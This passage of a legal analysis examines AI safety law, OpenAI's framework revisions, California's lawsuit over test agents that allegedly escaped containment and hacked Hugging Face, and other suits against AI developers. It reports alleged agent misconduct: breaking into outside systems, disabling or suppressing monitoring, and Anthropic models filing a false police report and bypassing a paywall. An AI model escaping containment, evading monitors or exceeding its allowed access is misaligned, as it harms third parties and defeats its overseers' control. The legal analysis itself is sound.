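Developers need to revise their frameworks as tests go out of date, and SB 53 requires developers to review them every year. A revision can also remove a commitment, as OpenAI's April 2025 revision did.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a danger in itself and barred the release of any model that still rated "high" in a tracked category after the company added safeguards. The 2025 version split autonomy into parts. AI self-improvement stayed a tracked category, while long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, became a "research category". High long-range autonomy requires a report on safeguards only when the model also reaches a high level in a tracked category. The old version would have barred the release of a model with high long-range autonomy and no other tracked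 danger, but the new version does not.

OpenAI disclosed the change in a box in the new document and gave its reasons, including that its account of how these dangers would arise was not yet mature. That is better than changing the document without notice. SB 53, which came later, would not have required much more. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the developer to get anyone's approval or to give a good justification.

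The 30-day publication window also leaves unclear which version of a framework binds the developer before the new one is published. Suppose a developer drops a required test on March 1, releases a model on March 2 and publishes the new framework on March 31. The attorney general could argue that the old version was still binding on March 2 because it was the only one the public could read. The developer could answer that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change. The law could prevent this dispute by making changes take effect only after publication.

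### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken its own framework began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

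The disagreement is about a table in the framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment, meaning the model acting contrary to the company's intentions. This protection applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so the state would have to look at how OpenAI used the model internally as well as at its public release.

OpenAI replied that the extra protection is needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

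The Midas Project has the better argument on the text alone. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's column describing the risk, and the column on safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is still a plausible account of what the drafters meant, because the risk is that an autonomous model could get past the company's own monitoring, and protection against misalignment is the natural response. A judge would also have to decide whether a company can narrow a ten-month-old promise in a report it publishes on the day of release.

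The facts are disputed too. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its experts' judgment showed no long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on a measure of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had handled uncertainty about cybersecurity more cautiously. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explained that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but applied the label because it could not rule this out.

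That caution gives OpenAI another defense, because the framework requires the safeguards for models that "cross" the threshold and the company never conceded that this model did. The defense has some substance, because if it failed, a developer that labeled a model High as a precaution would take on legal duties that a less cautious developer could avoid by calling the evidence inconclusive.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court seems to have ruled on the allegation.

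### What survived in the SolarWinds case

Data security law has a close parallel. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks, and up to 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, installed them. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

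Starting in late 2017, SolarWinds told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that people inside the company knew otherwise. Many employees had administrator rights, and the password for one server was "solarwinds123".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue because its descriptions of passwords and access were specific enough to be false. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its commitment to security, because general praise would not mislead a reasonable investor.

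The SEC also challenged SolarWinds' security itself, arguing that poor protection of the company's systems violated a law requiring adequate "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer rejected this because the law concerns financial accounting. The claims that survived therefore depended on what SolarWinds had told the public. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before a trial, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

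### Does this reward honesty or silence?

SolarWinds could have avoided the surviving claims by posting nothing about its passwords. Large AI developers in California don't have that option, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework and to report on each new model. The state also doesn't have to prove that a developer meant to deceive investors. In these two respects, SB 53 improves on liability for voluntary statements.

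But a developer can still protect itself by being vague. Suppose one company promises 30 days of biological testing and does 25, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does five. The attorney general can easily prove that the first company broke its commitment, even though it tested for five times as long. The second company could plausibly argue that five days was appropriate. After such a case, a lawyer would advise the first company to remove the number from next year's framework.

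The $1 million cap makes this less of a problem than larger penalties would, though a company may worry more about publicity and about injured people citing the violation in their own lawsuits than about the fine. Companies also have reasons to write substantive frameworks. Customers and investors may distrust an empty one, and OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the EU's Code of Practice, so satisfying only California would not be enough. Nobody seems to have measured whether frameworks have become vaguer since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's use of two documents is consistent with fear of liability but doesn't prove that this was the reason.

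Lawmakers could require every framework to name the tests the developer will run, the results that would stop a release and what the developer will do if a test is inconclusive. The company that promised 30 days of testing would then gain nothing by deleting the number, and the other company, which gave no number, would have to supply one. It could still promise only five days, and regulators could not reject that promise if the law let them check only whether companies keep their commitments.

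## What do the first lawsuits against AI developers show?

A state doesn't need an AI safety law to sue a developer for careless testing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older and broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face hack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. The judge will have to decide how carefully a company must contain models it has not released. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the claims, so most of the public evidence is the state's allegations and OpenAI's own statements.

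### The breakout and the investigation

California and OpenAI agree that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, running on experimental models that lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It also alleges that for weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping and misusing other organizations' systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

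The state also alleges a wider pattern, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information and on OpenAI's own critical systems. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, because opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a government database might each count as one incident.

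OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

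The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued about seven weeks later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI produced little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court seems to have decided who is right.

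The lawsuit gives the state a better way to get evidence. OpenAI must now hand over relevant documents, the state can question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalize a refusal. The company can still object that a request is too broad or would expose trade secrets.

### Why didn't Bonta rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and Bonta doesn't seem to have explained why. The state had already said that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In February, during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

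There are other likely reasons. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would need a promise precise enough to prove a breach, but the framework's general promises about safeguards are vague. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation and has no provision for injunctions, while the Unfair Competition Law expressly allows them.

The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty looks smaller, at $2,500 per violation, but judges have a lot of freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted only 80 losses of control, but up to $250 million if the judge counted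 a misleading safety claim once for each of 100,000 customers who received it.

The judge must also consider how serious, persistent and willful the violations were, and how much the company can afford. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The state could win without proving that motive, but proving it might increase the penalty.

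### Three claims under the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state has to prove only one of the three, and it doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators deliberately wrote the law broadly enough to cover new kinds of misconduct. A judge decides these cases without a jury, so the parties should at least get reasons for the result.

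To prove that the conduct was **unlawful**, the state must show that OpenAI violated some other law. Computer crime laws are an obvious choice, but they generally require someone to have accessed a computer knowingly. OpenAI could answer that no employee knew about the break-in and that an agent's "knowledge" is not the company's. The state's case would be stronger if it could prove that staff knew agents were escaping and let the tests continue.

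The state might also use SB 53's ban on false statements if OpenAI misdescribed its monitoring in a statement about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could defend a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Ordinary carelessness would probably not be enough, because courts usually require a violation of a statute or regulation for this claim.

**Unfair.** This claim comes closest to a general duty of reasonable care. It is also the least predictable, because California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the victim is not a competitor. They have used three tests:

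- whether the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct
- whether the conduct violates a policy found in a specific law
- whether it meets the FTC's three-part test for unfairness

The California Supreme Court has not chosen among the three tests, so a company can't be sure which one a judge will apply, although very poor safeguards might fail all three.

Suppose that disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have cost OpenAI $10 million in delays, and that the hack cost its victims $2 million. A judge who counted only the damage done might find the decision to stay connected acceptable. But if there had also been a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents would cause $50 billion in damage, the expected harm would rise by $50 million, and the same decision would look unfair.

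OpenAI could argue that nobody had settled how to contain agents this capable. Bonta told reporters that the law is the same for "a car or a toy" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). But makers of cars and toys can check their products against detailed safety requirements, which weakens the comparison. Johnson reported testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, so OpenAI's methods may have been fairly ordinary. A judge could still find the whole industry careless, as Hand did in the T.J. Hooper case.

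The state would have a stronger case if it could prove its allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It would not have to persuade a judge that a safeguard was necessary, because OpenAI itself had thought it was. If a policy required two people to approve any test of a model with its safeguards removed, and the records showed only one approval, a judge could understand that failure without choosing between rival experts. But a company's policy doesn't conclusively prove what reasonable care requires.

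OpenAI can also point out that the hack did little lasting harm. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) says it did no serious damage. That could weaken the state's case under the FTC's test, which requires actual or likely substantial injury. The state still has better facts than the FTC had in D-Link, where the agency had not identified anyone who had suffered even an annoyance. Here, agents did break into Hugging Face, which had to deal with the attack.

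To show that OpenAI's conduct was fraudulent, the state must prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to prevent real-world damage, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate.

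The deception claim is probably the easiest to decide, because a judge can compare a statement with a record. If OpenAI had written that staff watched every test around the clock, logs showing an unwatched weekend would nearly prove the statement false. The state would have a harder case if OpenAI had written only that it took security seriously, because OpenAI could object that general praise doesn't mislead reasonable people. That objection defeated part of the SolarWinds case. OpenAI could also point to its many public warnings that its models might misbehave.

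OpenAI might also raise a free speech defense, arguing that statements about research are not advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and the court held that a business's factual statements about its own operations could be commercial speech. OpenAI's statements to customers about its testing seem fairly similar to Nike's, but a research paper or testimony to lawmakers would be easier to defend.

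### Is careless testing a public nuisance?

Traditional public nuisances include blocked roads and polluted rivers. California must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people.

Causation is the easiest part to prove, because the agents were OpenAI's own. The number of people affected is more doubtful, because OpenAI can describe the main incident as an attack on one private company that ended in July. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. According to Barmann, Bonta's complaint raises fears about power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

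California courts can stop a nuisance before anyone is hurt, but they require more than a speculative danger. The state can argue that another attack is likely if agents are still breaking into outside systems after months of fixes, but its case for a continuing nuisance is much weaker if 75 of the 80 incidents were harmless and all of them predate August.

The judge would again weigh the seriousness of the interference against the usefulness of the testing to decide whether the interference was unreasonable. Developers need to test hacking ability, and tests run with all of a model's safeguards on may not show what it can do. The state can accept this and still argue that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a more secure environment.

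OpenAI's point about other labs has some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a separate suit by advocacy groups, describes one incident in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another in which an Anthropic model got past a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. But similar conduct by other labs doesn't excuse OpenAI's. The argument may also help the state, because if every major lab had identified the danger, OpenAI could hardly call the attack unforeseeable.

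Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The court was concerned that extending nuisance law this far would let judges regulate almost any product, and OpenAI will probably raise the same concern.

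### Can the state use OpenAI's fixes as evidence?

OpenAI reported in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. California's evidence rules generally don't let a party use this change to argue that the company should have made it before July. A party can't use precautions taken after an event to prove negligence or other "culpable conduct" in connection with it, because a company might otherwise leave a dangerous system alone to avoid creating evidence against itself.

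The rule has limits. If OpenAI claimed that it could not have tested its models without internet access, the state could use the change to show otherwise. The state might also argue that the rule doesn't cover claims that can succeed without proof of fault. The California Supreme Court accepted that argument for defective products in 1974, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't always require proof of negligence or intent either. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the exception to claims under that law.

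The order of the 80 incidents could also matter. Suppose OpenAI disconnected one group of test machines in May, after an agent first escaped, but left another group connected until July. Because the May precaution came before the Hugging Face attack, the state could use it to show that OpenAI knew about the danger and had a way to reduce it.

The rule covers only precautions, so logs from July remain evidence even if OpenAI first read them in August. OpenAI may still try to keep its later internal reviews out of court by arguing that they were part of the repair or that its lawyers ordered them.

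OpenAI will also want to cite its fixes, because a judge normally won't order someone to stop doing something that has ended and is unlikely to happen again. The state could reply that OpenAI can reconnect its systems whenever it likes, and that the problems didn't end in July. According to Boone, Bonta claims OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even if the fixes defeated the request for an injunction, OpenAI could still owe penalties for what it did earlier.

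### What could a judge order?

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, since the agents escaped during testing and OpenAI wasn't selling those tests. The state would have to trace the profits to something else, such as sales helped by misleading safety claims or savings from releasing models sooner.

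An order to use "adequate safeguards" would be too vague, as the FTC's order against LabMD was. California courts also insist on clear orders and generally require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to punish someone for contempt. A workable order might forbid OpenAI from running models without their usual safeguards on any machine that can reach the internet. It might also require OpenAI to stop tests within a minute if monitoring fails and to notify the state within 72 hours whenever a model escapes.

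An engineer could follow that order, but it could go out of date quickly. A model might escape through another company's network or persuade an employee to copy something for it. The judge would need a way to change the order without letting the state rewrite it during a contempt hearing. For example, the court could have a technical monitor report to it and hold a yearly hearing on changes.

The fixed penalty for disobeying an injunction is not much of a threat to OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $6,000 per intentional violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A violation that lasted all year would cost at most about $2.2 million, so the judge's power to punish contempt would matter more.

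### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

California may also be able to enforce a binding agreement that OpenAI signed before Bonta allowed it to restructure its for-profit business in October 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement contains security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

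Bonta's leverage came from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the San Francisco Foundation argued in a petition that all the assets of such an organization belong to its charitable purpose, which the attorney general must protect. His power under charity law doesn't depend on whether OpenAI deceived customers or created a nuisance. It also extends to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business and a defendant in the new case.

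If the committee never reviewed a model that the agreement covers, the state could prove a breach from meeting records, without having to show that the omission caused the hack. But a promise to review a model does not guarantee a good review, and the duty might not apply to an experimental model before release. The state also cannot enforce the agreement against Google or Anthropic, because neither signed it.

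### Florida's case against ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the hack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It concerns ChatGPT as the public uses it, not models in a lab, and alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and was unsafe for children. Its ten claims include unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

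| | California | Florida | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | November 16 | June 1 | November 12 |
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Conduct | Testing experimental models | Designing and marketing ChatGPT | Developing frontier AI |
| Main relief | Injunction, penalties and profits | Injunction, damages and penalties | Injunction |

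The strengths and weaknesses of Florida's case are nearly the reverse of California's. Florida alleges deaths, so it can show serious harm much more easily. But it must connect ChatGPT's answers to what a user later did, and OpenAI can argue that a killer made his own decision. By contrast, no outside person came between the agents and the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

The requests for an injunction also differ greatly in precision. Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, without listing the risks or giving the wording of a warning. Its request about data from children under 13 is much easier to enforce because OpenAI would have to tell parents what it collects, get their verifiable consent and let them review the information. Florida could be this specific because federal rules on children's privacy already contain the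 details. No comparable rules exist for testing a chatbot's safety, and Florida alleges only that OpenAI's testing was not "adequate".

OpenAI may argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that its answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled on similar arguments in a mother's suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge let most of the case continue. For claims about the app's design, the judge treated it as a product, and was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not decide whether the company had been careless, and the parties later settled.

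Eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. A judge would still have to decide which values count and what evidence is enough, and researchers don't agree on either.

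### A suit to stop five companies

The advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have a much larger aim than California does. They argue in their complaint that the five companies "must be stopped" because they have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't understand.

These groups must pass a test that Bonta doesn't face. Since 2004, private parties suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Showing that AI might someday kill everyone, including the groups' members, would not be enough. An advocacy group can sometimes qualify by showing that it diverted staff from other work to respond to the practice.

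Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups take much of their evidence from the companies. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but they don't identify a particular safeguard that a company failed to use.

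An order to stop training frontier models could be much clearer than an order to use reasonable care, because a judge could set a computing limit and the companies would know whether they were below it. But the order would be hard to justify. The judge would have to weigh the possible disaster against lost medical research, jobs and national security, and California courts sometimes decline Unfair Competition Law cases that would make them set economic policy. California's narrower suit gives a judge more options, such as requiring OpenAI to isolate a test environment.

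### Does the state have enough people and evidence?

The first page of the complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. Three of them, Nicklas Akers, Stacey Schesser and Ian Hogg, also appear in *People v. Chrome Holding Co. et al.*, the California Attorney General's case against the company formerly called 23andMe. Eight experienced consumer protection lawyers can run a serious lawsuit, but they can't also inspect every frontier developer.

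The state could get help from local prosecutors and private lawyers, who can also enforce most of the existing state laws that apply to AI, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). Florida already has a private firm, Keller Postman, working on its case. Outside firms can add lawyers quickly, but in such cases they often take a share of the money recovered, which may lead them to care more about damages than about a detailed safety order.

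Technical experts are probably harder to find. The Criterion AI, a blog, reported that Bonta was "beefing up" his office's AI expertise, but one or two specialists would not be enough for a case of this size. If 300 agents each took an action every ten seconds for 60 hours, they would produce about 6.5 million log entries. A person who read one every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than three years to read them all. The state would need software to search the records and experts to explain the results to a judge.

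Hugging Face's records are important independent evidence. They should show when the agents arrived and what they did there, even if OpenAI's records are incomplete. But the state needs OpenAI's internal messages and monitoring logs to find out who approved the test, which warnings OpenAI's staff saw and why nobody stopped it. Some of those logs may never have existed if agents can disable monitoring.

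OpenAI could ask the judge to dismiss the case before the state gets most of this material. The judge would then assume that the allegations are true and decide only whether they describe a violation, so a ruling for the state would not mean that OpenAI's testing was careless. A trial court's ruling also would not bind other California judges, who must follow only the published decisions of higher courts.

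The case may well settle before then. States have recently won large settlements from technology companies, including $18 billion from Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement could get inspectors into OpenAI sooner than a trial would, and could require specific changes to its testing. But other developers might learn little from it about which precautions are adequate, as with most FTC settlements.
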